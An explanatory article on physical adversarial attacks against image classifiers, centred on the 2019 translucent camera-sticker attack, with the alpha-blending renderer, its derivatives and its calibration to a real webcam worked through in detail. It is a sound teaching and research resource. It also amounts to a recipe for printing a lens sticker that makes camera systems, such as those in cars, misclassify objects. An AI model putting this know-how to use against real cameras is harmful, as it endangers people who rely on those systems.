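# Differentiable rendering of semi-transparent occlusions for adversarial attacks on image classifiers

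## What is a semi-transparent overlay attack?

A semi-transparent overlay attack makes an image classifier give wrong answers by putting something partly see-through between the scene and the camera's image sensor. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. A person can still tell what is in the picture. The overlay can be a sticker, a coloured film or water on the lens. "Overlay" also refers to the digital imitations that researchers draw onto photographs to design and test these attacks.

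In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small coloured dots on a clear sheet with an office laser printer and stuck the sheet over a camera lens. The dots were solid ink, but they were so close to the lens that each appeared in the image as a faint, out-of-focus spot with the scene showing through. The researchers filmed a computer keyboard from many angles and distances and ran the frames through ResNet-50, a standard neural network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. With six dots on the sheet, the network labelled the keyboard a computer mouse in more than half the frames.

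The researchers chose the label "mouse" in advance, then used a computer search to find the dot positions and colours that made the classifier output it.

### Losses, gradients and what the attacker knows

ResNet-50 computes a probability for every label on its list and outputs the most probable one. A loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the given label's probability. The loss is about 0.2 for a label with probability 0.8 and about 3 for a label with probability 0.05. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the loss on the correct labels is low across a large set of photographs.

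To decide how to adjust the weights, the training program computes a gradient, which gives how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. An attacker can leave the weights fixed and use the same calculation to find how the loss on the correct label responds to changes in the picture, then change the picture to increase that loss.

The altered picture is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this as an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Using one against a trained model is called evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker interferes with training.

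In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Li and colleagues worked in the white-box setting. This assumes a lot about a real attacker, but NIST studies the setting because it tests a system against the worst case. The meaning of "gray-box" is less settled. NIST uses it for an attacker with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses "grey-box" for an attack built on one model and then used against another.

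An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, but they are also a more informative test. Classifiers make many mistakes on pictures that have only been rotated or cropped, so a wrong label alone is weak evidence that the dots caused it. Chance is a much less likely explanation when the classifier repeatedly gives the camera's images the label the attacker chose.

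The keyboard attack was also universal, meaning that one perturbation had to work on many images. Someone who tampers with a single image file can tailor the change to that file. A sticker stays as it is while the camera moves, so the same dots have to work on keyboards of different makes, from different sides and in different light. Li and colleagues therefore searched for the overlay π that maximises an average over many photographs x of keyboards:

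average of [ loss(f(π(x)), keyboard) − loss(f(π(x)), mouse) ]

Here f is the classifier and π(x) is the photograph with the overlay on it. With cross-entropy as the loss, the bracket simplifies to the logarithm of the mouse probability divided by the keyboard probability, which is positive exactly when "mouse" is more probable than "keyboard". If a clean photograph gets 0.8 for keyboard and 0.05 for mouse, the bracket is about −2.8. If the overlay changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the bracket rises to about +0.7.

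### Small changes everywhere, or a few large smooth ones

Most research on adversarial examples instead lets the attacker add any pattern δ to the image, pixel by pixel, as long as δ is small under some norm, a rule for measuring size. Guesmi and colleagues list three common norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.

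A common limit for the L∞ norm is 8/255, a change of about 0.03 if each colour channel runs from 0 to 1. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) gives this limit for the most commonly reported task in RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their robustness on small photographs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that ResNet-50 normally takes, holds 150,528 values, and the attacker can raise or lower each one independently within the limit.

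An overlay made of dots gives the attacker far less freedom. The perturbation is parametric, meaning that a handful of numbers determines the whole pattern. For each dot, these are its position, colour, size, opacity and how softly it fades at the edge. Li and colleagues fixed the size, opacity and softness by measuring how real dots affected their camera, so only position and colour were left to choose. A six-dot sticker therefore requires choosing twelve coordinates and six colours.

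Dots give the attacker less freedom than an L∞-bounded perturbation, but they can change individual pixels more. A dot with an opacity of 0.3 replaces 30% of a pixel's value with the dot's own colour. A white dot over a black pixel therefore moves each channel from 0 to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual L∞ limit. The change is smaller towards the edge of the dot and where the scene is already close to the dot's colour, but the dot can still exceed the limit over much of its area. Li and colleagues used an opacity of 0.3 to illustrate their model, with a radius of 40 pixels, so that a single dot covers about a tenth of the picture. The opacity of a real printed dot depends on the camera.

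| | Norm-bounded perturbation | Six-dot overlay |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | 150,528 pixel values | 12 coordinates, 6 colours |
| Largest change to a channel | about 0.03 (at 8/255) | up to 0.3 (at opacity 0.3) |
| Pattern | any, including fine noise | smooth, blurred spots |

The dot is a huge perturbation under the L∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel value, not how the changes are arranged. It can still pass for a smudge, because neighbouring pixels shift together and the shapes in the scene stay recognizable underneath.

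Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) had already made the general argument with computer-generated scenes in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. They pointed out that pixel values measure light that has met objects, and that a limit on pixel changes is unrelated to how images form. They proposed limiting changes to the scene's physical description instead. In their comparison, altering the lighting or an object's shape changed some pixels by as much as 0.82 and the image still looked fairly natural, whereas direct pixel changes of the same L∞ size looked plainly artificial.

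The norm also permits fine, grainy noise that nobody could produce by sticking something on a lens, because the optics would blur the detail away. Even noise printed on an object tends to disappear when a camera photographs it, and *VIPA* (2026), a work on projector attacks, still lists this among the main complications of moving attacks out of the digital domain. So a classifier could do well under the 8/255 limit and still be vulnerable to dots, and a failure under that limit would not show whether a real sticker could exploit the weakness.

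Parametric limits do not guarantee a subtle result. A fully opaque dot the size of the picture also has a position, a colour, a size and an opacity, so subtlety depends on the range allowed for each number. When Li and colleagues let all the numbers vary freely, they got a stronger attack, but its opaque, brightly coloured spots could not have been reproduced on a clear sheet by their printer. They therefore took the ranges from photographs of real dots.

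### Differentiable rendering

Rendering means computing an image from a description. In an overlay attack, the renderer is a function that takes a clean photograph and the numbers that describe the overlay, and returns the photograph with the overlay on it. The renderer is differentiable if one can calculate the rate at which the pixels change as each of those numbers changes.

With such a renderer the attacker can connect the classifier's loss to the position of a dot. The classifier supplies the effect of each pixel on the loss. The renderer supplies the effect of the dot's position on each pixel. Multiply the two for every pixel, add up the results, and the sum is the effect of the dot's position on the loss. This is the chain rule of calculus, which for an overlay with parameters θ and a rendered image I reads:

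∂loss/∂θ = ∂loss/∂I · ∂I/∂θ

For example, the gradient might indicate that moving the third dot one pixel to the right would raise the loss by about 0.02. Software for training neural networks computes gradients automatically, and Li and colleagues wrote their renderer in one such package, PyTorch. Without the gradient, an attacker has to draw the overlay at many trial settings and compare the scores. Several later attacks work this way, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of overlay parameters.

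In the research literature, "differentiable rendering" usually involves three-dimensional scenes. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 works on its use in adversarial attacks, nearly all about such scenes, where the attacker adjusts, for example, the surface pattern of a car or the shape of an object. It counted 15 works that alter textures, 7 that alter geometry, 2 that alter lighting and 1 that alters the sensor. The survey does not include the 2019 sticker. The sticker's renderer only paints spots on a finished photograph, without modelling objects or lamps, so it is quick to compute and works with any labelled photograph. It uses the same principle that Liu and colleagues applied to lighting and shape.

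### An attacker who can reach the lens

A sticker on a camera lens affects every picture the camera takes, whereas a sticker on a stop sign can mislead only the cameras that pass the sign. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes this difference, for cars, as one between an attack bound to a vehicle and an attack fixed to a location. With a lens sticker, the attacker doesn't need to touch the target object, such as a keyboard, or know which keyboard the camera will see. The sticker's dots appear over everything in view, but the search that produced them targeted only one class of object, so their effect on other objects, such as a coffee mug, is unplanned.

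An overlay attack requires access to the camera. He and colleagues, who use a scratch instead of a sticker, assume that the attacker is alone with the camera once, for about as long as routine parking, servicing or an inspection would allow. By contrast, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) notes that patches on objects require no direct access to the system under attack.

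A semi-transparent overlay makes the classifier mislabel a picture that still looks usable, whereas an operator will notice a lens that has been painted black. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu et al., 2025) describes this as the basic trade-off for every attack on a camera's imaging. The overlay has to disturb the picture enough to fool the model but not enough to draw attention.

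Researchers disagree about how inconspicuous a dotted sticker is. Li and colleagues thought that viewers would mistake the spots for dust, if they noticed them at all, but did not test this. He and colleagues call the sticker conspicuous, since it leaves the same marks in every frame and has no innocent explanation once somebody finds it on the lens. The disagreement is partly about who is looking, since a person watching the video may well ignore a few faint spots, while a mechanic cleaning the lens would almost certainly notice a plastic sheet.

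Overlays on the lens are one of several ways to attack a vision system through the physical world. The categories below follow He and colleagues.

| Where the perturbation sits | Examples | What it affects | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the scene | patches and stickers on objects, posters | any camera that views the object | access to the object or its surroundings |
| In the light | projectors, lasers | whatever the camera records while the light is on | equipment within range, during the attack |
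| On the camera | dotted stickers, extra lenses, scratches | one camera, wherever it goes | access to the camera, once |

An attacker can project light without touching the object or the camera, and can switch it off. Bright surroundings weaken the projected light. Early projection attacks tended to work only for one classifier and one camera position, and *CAPAA* (2025) and then *VIPA* aimed to remove these limits.

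Surveys classify the dotted lens sticker differently. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) sort attacks by whether the attacker modifies the object, the camera or the space between them. They group the lens sticker with stickers on cars and hats, and reserve the "camera" category for attacks on the shutter and the camera's image processing. Wei, Pu and colleagues classify the lens sticker as disturbed camera imaging. For judging risk, it is more useful to classify attacks by what the attacker needs access to, which makes the sticker an attack on the camera.

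"Transparency attacks", named by McKee and Noever (2024) in *Transparency Attacks*, are a separate kind of attack from semi-transparent overlays. They exploit the alpha channel, the part of some image files that stores how transparent each pixel is. A viewing program uses this channel to blend the picture with its background, while most recognition software discards it, so the person and the model receive different pictures from the same file. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, found that 98 of the 100 recognition systems they examined discard the channel, and Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, extended the attack to video. These attacks need no access to a lens and no gradient from the target model, and they stop working if the software blends the file the way the viewer does before classifying it.

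## How is a translucent dot drawn so that gradients can pass through it?

Li and colleagues draw a dot by mixing every pixel of the photograph with the dot's colour. Graphics programmers call this alpha blending, and alpha is the dot's share of the mixture. If a pixel has the value x in the photograph and the dot has the colour γ (gamma), the rendered pixel I is

I = (1 − alpha) · x + alpha · γ

Colour values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The renderer applies the formula to the red, green and blue channels separately, with the same alpha for all three. An alpha of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and an alpha of 1 replaces it with the dot's colour.

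Alpha is highest at the centre of the dot and fades outwards. For the pixel in row i and column j, and a dot centred on row i₀ and column j₀,

alpha = alpha_max · exp(−d^β)

d = [(i − i₀)² + (j − j₀)²] / r²

The square brackets contain the squared distance from the pixel to the centre. Dividing this by r² gives d, which is 0 at the centre, 1 at a distance of r and 4 at a distance of 2r. The exponential factor exp(−d^β) is 1 at the centre and shrinks towards 0 further out. The alpha mask is the map of the resulting opacities over the whole picture.

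| Parameter | Allowed values | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| γ | three numbers from 0 to 1 | the dot's colour |
| i₀, j₀ | any real numbers | the position of the centre |
| r | any positive number | the size of the dot |
| alpha_max | 0 to 1 | the opacity at the centre |
| β (beta) | any positive number | how sharply the opacity drops |

Each dot has eight parameters, so a six-dot overlay has 48. A dot's centre can lie between pixels, so when an optimiser shifts it by a hundredth of a pixel, the image changes slightly.

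Beta is the falloff exponent. At a distance of r, d is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the opacity there is exp(−1), or 37% of its maximum, whatever beta is. Raising beta makes the dot more opaque inside that distance and more transparent outside it. With r = 40 pixels, the opacity as a share of its maximum is:

| Beta | 20 pixels from the centre | 40 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
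| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 1 | 78% | 37% | 11% |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 37% | 0% |

Pixels closer to the dot's center than r have near-maximum opacity only when beta is large. Li and colleagues call r the effective radius and leave out this condition, but in their own illustration beta is 1, and the opacity at distance r is almost two thirds below its maximum.

Since d already contains a squared distance, beta = 1 gives a Gaussian spot, which is a bell curve rotated around its centre. Its standard deviation is r/√2, or about 28 pixels when r is 40. *NURBS Splatting* (Qiu and Zhou, 2026) uses the same opacity formula and the same kind of blending to draw the smooth curves of computer-aided design as rows of overlapping Gaussian spots.

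The blending formula only approximates what a camera records, though Li and colleagues consider the approximation good when there is enough light. One source of error is that image files normally store brightness on a curved scale, whereas light from the dot and the scene mixes before the camera applies that curve. On a typical curve, a mixture of 23% white light and 77% mid-grey light is stored as about 0.66, but blending the stored values directly gives 0.62. The gap is wider over dark parts of a scene, so no single value of alpha_max can remove it everywhere.

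### The origins of alpha blending

Film studios were combining separately filmed elements decades before they had computers. To put a spacecraft in front of a starfield, they used a matte, an extra strip of film that was clear where the spacecraft belonged and opaque elsewhere. In *Alpha and the History of Digital Compositing*, Smith (1995) dates the digital version to the winter of 1977–78. Ed Catmull, his colleague at New York Tech, was rendering objects over various backgrounds and had to repeat the slow process for each background. Catmull suggested saving the opacity of every pixel along with its colour, so that the finished object could go over any background, and Smith wrote the software overnight. They called the opacity value alpha, after the Greek letter in the standard formula for a point between A and B, alpha · A + (1 − alpha) · B.

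Porter and Duff (1984), in *Compositing Digital Images*, made this systematic by listing twelve ways to combine two pictures that carry an alpha value at each pixel. Their "over" operation places picture A in front of picture B. When B is opaque, it reduces to the formula that Li and colleagues use, with the dot as A and the photograph as B. Porter and Duff also insisted that compositing preserve the soft edges of the elements. They were concerned with how the finished picture looked, since hard edges appear jagged.

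Catmull's reason for storing opacity also applies to a universal attack. The alpha mask and dot colours do not depend on the photograph, so the renderer can compute one overlay and apply it to a thousand pictures of keyboards.

*Interpreting Alpha* (Glassner, 2015) showed that alpha is the product of coverage, the fraction of a pixel's area that something occupies, and opacity, the fraction of light it blocks. A solid shape over a third of a pixel and a one-third opaque sheet over all of it both give an alpha of 1/3. This helps to explain why a solid ink dot on a lens produces a translucent spot. The light that reaches one pixel has passed through a whole area of the lens, and the dot covers only part of that area. The same blending formula can also describe a tinted film that covers the whole area but lets some of the light through.

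### How a pixel changes with each parameter

To differentiate the renderer, it helps to write the blending formula as

I = x + alpha · (γ − x)

The derivative with respect to the dot's colour is then simply alpha. If alpha is 0.234, brightening the dot by 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.0234. The derivative with respect to alpha is γ − x, the difference between the dot's colour and the photograph. Since alpha is proportional to alpha_max,

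∂I/∂alpha_max = (γ − x) · alpha / alpha_max

The position takes three steps, because the centre affects d, d affects alpha, and alpha affects the pixel:

∂I/∂alpha = γ − x

∂alpha/∂d = −alpha · β · d^(β−1)

∂d/∂i₀ = −2(i − i₀) / r²

Multiplying them together, the two minus signs cancel:

∂I/∂i₀ = (γ − x) · alpha · β · d^(β−1) · 2(i − i₀) / r²

The derivative for the column j₀ is the same with j in place of i. For the radius and the falloff exponent, which matter when fitting the renderer to a real camera, the same method gives

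∂I/∂r = (γ − x) · alpha · 2β · d^β / r

∂I/∂β = −(γ − x) · alpha · d^β · ln d

For example, suppose a white dot (γ = 1) lies over a grey area (x = 0.5), with r = 40, alpha_max = 0.3 and beta = 1. A pixel 20 pixels from the centre along one axis has d = 400/1600 = 0.25, so alpha is 0.3 · exp(−0.25) = 0.234. The rendered value is 0.5 + 0.234 · 0.5 = 0.617. The derivative with respect to the centre is 0.5 · 0.234 · 2 · 20/1600, or about 0.0029 per pixel of movement. Redrawing the dot one pixel closer raises the rendered value from 0.6168 to 0.6197, which matches the derivative.

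| Distance from the centre (pixels) | Alpha | Rendered value | Change per pixel of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.234 | 0.617 | 0.0029 |
| 28 | 0.184 | 0.592 | 0.0032 |
| 40 | 0.110 | 0.555 | 0.0028 |
| 80 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.0003 |
| 120 | 0.00004 | 0.50002 | 0.000003 |

The pixel under the centre barely changes when the dot moves slightly, because the top of the bell curve is flat. The change is largest about 28 pixels from the centre, where the curve is steepest. At 120 pixels, it is about a thousand times smaller than at 20.

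An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per channel, spaced 0.0039 apart. Moving the dot one pixel therefore changes each grey pixel in the example by less than one level. The renderer must pass unrounded numbers to the classifier, because rounding to the nearest level would turn these gradual changes into occasional jumps and make the derivatives zero.

The factor γ − x also makes the position and opacity gradients depend on the contrast between the dot and the image beneath it. A white dot over a white wall is invisible, so moving it or making it more opaque changes nothing. Only the derivative with respect to colour is nonzero there, because darkening the dot would make it visible. A white dot can therefore have a strong position gradient on a photograph of a black keyboard and hardly any on one of a white keyboard.

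### From the classifier's loss to the dot's position

The position derivative can now go into the chain rule. With g as the derivative of the loss with respect to one channel of one rendered pixel, the rule gives

∂loss/∂i₀ = sum over all pixels and channels of [ g · (γ − x) · alpha · β · d^(β−1) · 2(i − i₀) / r² ]

PyTorch computes g for all 150,528 values of the picture in one backward pass through the network, then continues back through the blending formula to the dots. The classifier accounts for nearly all the computation.

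Suppose only two pixels affect the loss, one 20 pixels to the right of a white dot's centre and one 20 pixels to the left, both on the grey background of the example. Brightening the right pixel raises the loss at a rate of 3, and brightening the left pixel raises it at a rate of 1. Moving the dot to the right brightens the right pixel by 0.0029 per pixel of movement and darkens the left one by the same amount. The loss therefore rises at a rate of 3 · 0.0029 − 1 · 0.0029, or about 0.006, per pixel of movement, so an attacker who wants a higher loss should move the dot to the right.

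The position gradient measures a difference between opposite sides of the dot, so if the two rates were equal, the sum would be zero even though the dot might be greatly disrupting the classifier where it is. But the derivative with respect to colour is alpha, which is positive everywhere, so the colour gradient adds up g over the whole dot, with the most weight at the centre.

If all pixels had the same contrast with the dot and affected the loss equally strongly, about 95% of the total weight in the position sum would lie within 80 pixels of the dot's centre in the example. A circle of that radius covers 40% of a 224-by-224 picture, so the position gradient of a dot with r = 40 depends on a large area. The gradient gives almost no indication of whether there is a better place for the dot outside that area.

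Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Photometric Ambiguity for Accurate Gaussian-Splatting Surface Reconstruction*, made a similar calculation for the size and shape of a Gaussian spot, but they use many such spots to reconstruct surfaces from photographs. Assuming the same error at every pixel, they found that the region beyond three standard deviations (85 pixels in the example) supplies only about 6% as much gradient as the region inside. Their spots tended to grow too large because errors in the faint outer parts had too little influence to shrink them again. A camera-sticker attack avoids this problem when it fixes the radius by measurement, as Li, Schmidt and Kolter did.

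For a universal attack, the renderer repeats the calculation on each photograph and adds up the results. The dots are the same for every photograph, but x and g differ. If the result from one keyboard photograph would move a dot left and the result from another would move it right, the two partly cancel, and the sum gives the direction that helps on the whole set.

### Several dots

To draw several dots, the renderer paints the first on the photograph, the second on the result, and so on. Where two dots overlap, the later one covers part of the earlier one, so the order can change the colour. Take a grey pixel of 0.5 under a white dot and a black dot, each with an opacity of 0.3 at that pixel:

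- White, then black: the white dot gives 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65, and the black dot brings this down to 0.7 · 0.65 = 0.455.
- Black, then white: the black dot gives 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35, and the white dot brings this up to 0.7 · 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.545.

The gap of 0.09 is the two opacities multiplied together and then by the difference between the two colours. It is zero if the dots have the same colour, and negligible where either dot has almost faded out.

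The order doesn't affect how much of the scene shows through, which is 0.7 · 0.7, or 49%, in both cases. In Glassner's example, two plastic sheets with opacities of 0.3 and 0.4 together pass 0.7 · 0.6 = 42% of the light, whichever is on top. Because these fractions multiply, limiting each dot's opacity does not limit the opacity of the whole overlay. Six dots of opacity 0.3 in the same place would leave 12% of the scene visible.

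The dependence on order is partly an artefact of the renderer. Porter and Duff assumed in their arithmetic that two shapes overlap by chance within a pixel, and pointed out that one can do better if the shapes are known to lie side by side. Two dots on a clear sheet usually lie side by side. Even when their blurred spots overlap in the image, the ink covers separate parts of the lens, so the two opacities should add up and the order should not matter. The error is modest as long as the dots are some distance apart. If a white and a black dot like those in the example are 56 pixels apart, each has an opacity of 0.18 halfway between them, and swapping the order changes that pixel by about 0.03.

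Painting dots in sequence need not be slow, even for a large set of photographs. Porter and Duff wanted several foreground elements to combine into a single one before meeting the background, and the "over" operation allows this. Any stack of dots reduces to one combined opacity A and one colour contribution C at each pixel:

I = (1 − A) · x + C

For white followed by black in the example, A is 0.51 and C is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21, which gives 0.49 · 0.5 + 0.21 = 0.455 as before. So however many dots the attacker uses, the overlay only scales down the contrast of the scene and adds a fixed amount of colour to each pixel.

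Gradients pass through a stack of dots by the same rule as light. If a second dot covers the first, the effect of a change in the first on the final picture is multiplied by (1 − alpha) of the second. *HiGS* (2026), a system that builds three-dimensional scenes out of huge numbers of translucent spots, uses this rule in its gradient calculation. It multiplies the contribution of everything behind a spot by that spot's (1 − alpha), and sums each spot's gradient over pixels. With six dots in one place at opacity 0.3, the gradient of the bottom dot shrinks to 0.7⁵, or 17%, of what it would be with nothing on top, so the dot can still be adjusted. Under a fully opaque dot the factor would be zero, and the optimiser would get no information about anything underneath.

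The order in which the dots are painted has no gradient, because there is no intermediate state between "white on top" and "black on top". Li and colleagues therefore number the dots and always paint them in numerical order.

### Hard and soft edges

If a crisp disc replaces the soft dot, with an opacity of 0.3 within 40 pixels of its centre and 0 outside, a grey pixel 20 pixels from the centre has a rendered value of 0.65. That value stays the same when the disc moves by one pixel, so its derivative with respect to the disc's position is zero. A pixel outside the disc stays at 0.5, and its derivative is also zero. At the edge, the value jumps from 0.5 to 0.65, so it has no derivative there. The chain-rule sum for the position is therefore zero for every photograph and classifier.

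Yet moving the disc one pixel to the right covers about 80 new pixels and uncovers about 80 on the other side, which may well change the loss. The calculation misses this because it computes the effect of an infinitely small movement on each pixel separately.

Moving the dot by one pixel changes the picture by a similar total amount whether the dot is a hard disc or a soft Gaussian spot. The changes in opacity over all pixels add up to about 48 for the disc and 43 for the spot. The spot's change is spread in small amounts over thousands of pixels, and every one of those amounts appears in the gradient.

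The falloff exponent, beta, moves the dot from one case to the other. With beta = 1, the opacity falls from 90% to 5% of its maximum between 13 and 69 pixels from the centre. With beta = 50, the same drop occurs between 39.1 and 40.4 pixels. The dot still has a derivative everywhere, but nearly all of the gradient comes from a ring little more than a pixel wide, where the derivatives are about fifty times as large as those at the same distance with beta = 1. *CubicSplat* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in renderers for line drawings, whose gradients can be zero almost everywhere or explosive near the boundaries. When beta is 0.5 or below, the opacity comes to a sharp point at the dot's centre and has no derivative with respect to position there.

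Hard edges were already a problem in three-dimensional rendering. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a white triangle among black ones. An ordinary renderer colours each pixel from the one triangle that covers it. Moving a corner of the white triangle slightly leaves a pixel inside it white, so the derivative is zero, although a larger movement would turn the pixel black. Researchers have tried several ways around this. One is to keep the crisp picture and substitute an approximate gradient. Another is to smooth only the thin line of pixels along each visible edge, a method *DiffCSG* (2024) extends to solid shapes made by joining and cutting simpler ones.

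Rhodin and colleagues chose a solution much closer to the camera-sticker dot. In Kato and colleagues' description, the method treats each object as a cloud that is most opaque at its centre and becomes transparent towards the boundary. This blurs objects that in reality have sharp outlines, which is a drawback in most graphics work. *CubicSplat* is largely an attempt to manage this trade-off. If the renderer is too exact, its gradients deteriorate, and if it is too rough, the optimiser solves the wrong problem.

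A dot on a lens avoids most of this conflict because a real dot is also out of focus. The blur that makes the gradient useful also makes the rendered dot look real, provided that its radius and falloff match those the camera produces.

Even a soft-edged shape gets no gradient from pixels beyond the point where it ends. The shapes in *Fourier Splatting* (2026), for example, fade to exactly zero at their boundary. Most of the remaining signal comes from the interior, so the boundaries tend to contract, and the system compensates with a substitute gradient for the pixels outside. The exponential in the dot formula, by contrast, never reaches zero, so in principle every pixel contributes to the position gradient. In practice distant pixels contribute almost nothing. In the grey example, the contribution is nearly a million times smaller at 160 pixels from the centre than at 20.

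Such a flat region can stop an optimiser, as Fischer and Ritschel (2022) show in *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing*. In their simplest example, a circle has to move until it matches a target circle. The gradient leads to the right position if the two overlap at the start, but otherwise a small move doesn't change the error, so the circle stays where it is. To avoid this, they average the renderings over many random shifts of the parameters, starting with large shifts and shrinking them as the search nears a solution. This works even when the renderer provides no derivatives, so it could also handle a crisp disc.

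Li and colleagues had the same difficulty even with soft dots. When they fitted the renderer to a photograph of a real dot, a starting position that did not overlap the dot gave no informative gradient for the position, and therefore none for the other parameters, so they had to start with a good guess of where the dot was. In an attack, the dot does not have to match a particular target, and it nearly always covers something that affects the loss. But the gradient only reflects how the loss changes over nearby positions, so a dot can settle in a mediocre position while a much better one lies on the other side of the picture.

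## How is the model fitted to what a real camera sees?

Calibration fits the renderer to photographs, so that it draws only dots a real camera would record. Li and colleagues calibrated theirs to an ordinary webcam, the Logitech C920. The lens's optics largely determine how big and how faint a dot looks, and rule out most of the patterns an attacker might want.

### Why an opaque speck becomes a faint blur

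An opaque speck on the lens looks translucent because it blocks only part of the light headed for any one pixel. That light enters the lens as a bundle about as wide as the aperture, the opening that lets light in. The bundles for neighbouring pixels overlap at the lens, so one speck slightly dims thousands of pixels.

NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) describes a way to calculate this, which Reg Willson developed at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for testing machine-vision software on artificially dusty pictures. In this model, the spot takes the shape of the aperture, which is usually round. Its darkness at a given pixel is the fraction of the bundle's cross-section that the speck covers. If the bundle has diameter D at the glass and the speck is an opaque disc of smaller diameter s, the opacity at the centre of the spot is

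alpha_max = (s / D)²

The size of the spot follows from the same geometry. A pixel is affected if its bundle touches the speck at all, which happens when the centres of the two are less than (D + s)/2 apart. The full width of the spot is therefore proportional to D + s. For a bundle 1.2 mm wide, this gives:

| Diameter of the dot | Opacity at the centre | Width of the spot, relative to that of the 0.6 mm dot |
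|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mm | 100% | 133% |
| 0.6 mm | 25% | 100% |
| 0.3 mm | 6% | 83% |
| 0.15 mm | 1.6% | 75% |

Shrinking the dot from 0.6 to 0.15 mm makes the spot sixteen times fainter but only a quarter narrower. The spot never gets narrower than 67% on this scale, because the width of the spot from a very small dot depends only on the aperture. Li and colleagues also found that shrinking a printed dot below a certain size made the spot fainter but no smaller. Their 0.025-inch (0.6 mm) dot produced a spot with an effective radius of 40 pixels. Making the dot much larger doesn't help the attacker either, because a dot wider than the bundle blocks some pixels completely and leaves a solid patch in the picture.

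The opacity also depends on the aperture, so a calibration made at one aperture is wrong at another. The f-number is the focal length divided by the aperture's diameter D, so going from f/11 to f/22 halves D. A small speck then blocks four times as much of each bundle, and its spot is about half as wide. The NASA model reproduces this trend, and its computed spots resemble those in test photographs at f/11, f/16 and f/22, though the only comparison in the brief is by eye.

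These optics also keep a fine pattern printed on the lens from showing up in the picture. If the pattern were a chessboard of 0.1 mm squares, a bundle of light 1.2 mm wide would cover more than a hundred squares wherever it passed through, about half of them black. Every pixel would lose about half its light, and the picture would look evenly darkened. Fewer than three dots with an effective radius of 40 pixels fit side by side across a 224-pixel picture, so the attacker can control only coarse variations in colour and brightness.

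Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009) explain in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* that the scene stays sharp when the lens is dirty. The lens blurs the dirt, and the blurred dirt scales the brightness of each pixel separately. Edges in the scene lose contrast but don't move. Alpha blending also treats each pixel separately, so it is a reasonable model for a dot on the front of a lens.

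A mask placed in the aperture affects every pixel alike, because the bundles of light for all pixels pass through the same area there. A model that draws a local spot would therefore be wrong for such a mask. In *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?*, Boloor, Wu and colleagues simulated the mask as a blur of the entire picture, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights cannot be negative, because a mask can only pass or block light.

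### Measuring the dots

People who simulate dirty lenses for non-adversarial software tests often choose the spots' properties by hand. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) draws each dust grain as a Gaussian dip in brightness and puts 30 to 100 of them on a picture, a number chosen by trial and error to darken the picture noticeably. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test suite for robots that map their surroundings by camera, draws 15 to 150 dark out-of-focus spots with adjustable radius, opacity and colour, and keeps them in place from frame to frame. Plausible spots are good enough for these tests, but an attacker who intends to print the result needs simulated spots that match those a particular camera records.

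Li and colleagues started with pairs of photographs of the same view, one through a clean lens and one with a printed dot in front of it. They applied the renderer to the clean photograph x and adjusted its parameters θ until the result matched the photograph with the real dot, x′. In symbols, they looked for the θ that maximises

SSIM(π(x; θ), x′)

SSIM stands for structural similarity. It compares two pictures in small windows and averages the scores. With m₁ and m₂ as the mean brightness of a window in the two pictures, s₁ and s₂ as the standard deviations of brightness and cov as the covariance, the score for the window is

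SSIM = [2 · m₁ · m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)] · [2 · cov / (s₁² + s₂²)]

apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness. The second compares texture, and it drops if the pattern in one picture is weaker than in the other or differently arranged. Identical windows score 1.

The texture term helps to separate a dot's opacity from its colour. Suppose a patch of keyboard has a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the real dot is white with an opacity of 0.3. The mean rises to 0.65 and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. A light grey dot of colour 0.75 with an opacity of 0.6 would give the same mean, but it would hide more of the keys and reduce the standard deviation to 0.08. The brightness factor for the grey dot is 1, but the texture factor is only 0.86, which lets the fitting procedure exclude it. The two dots would be indistinguishable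 over a blank wall, which has no texture, so calibration photographs need some detail behind the dot.

Because the renderer and SSIM are both differentiable, Li and colleagues could fit the parameters by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains a neural network. They adjusted one group of parameters at a time while holding the others fixed.

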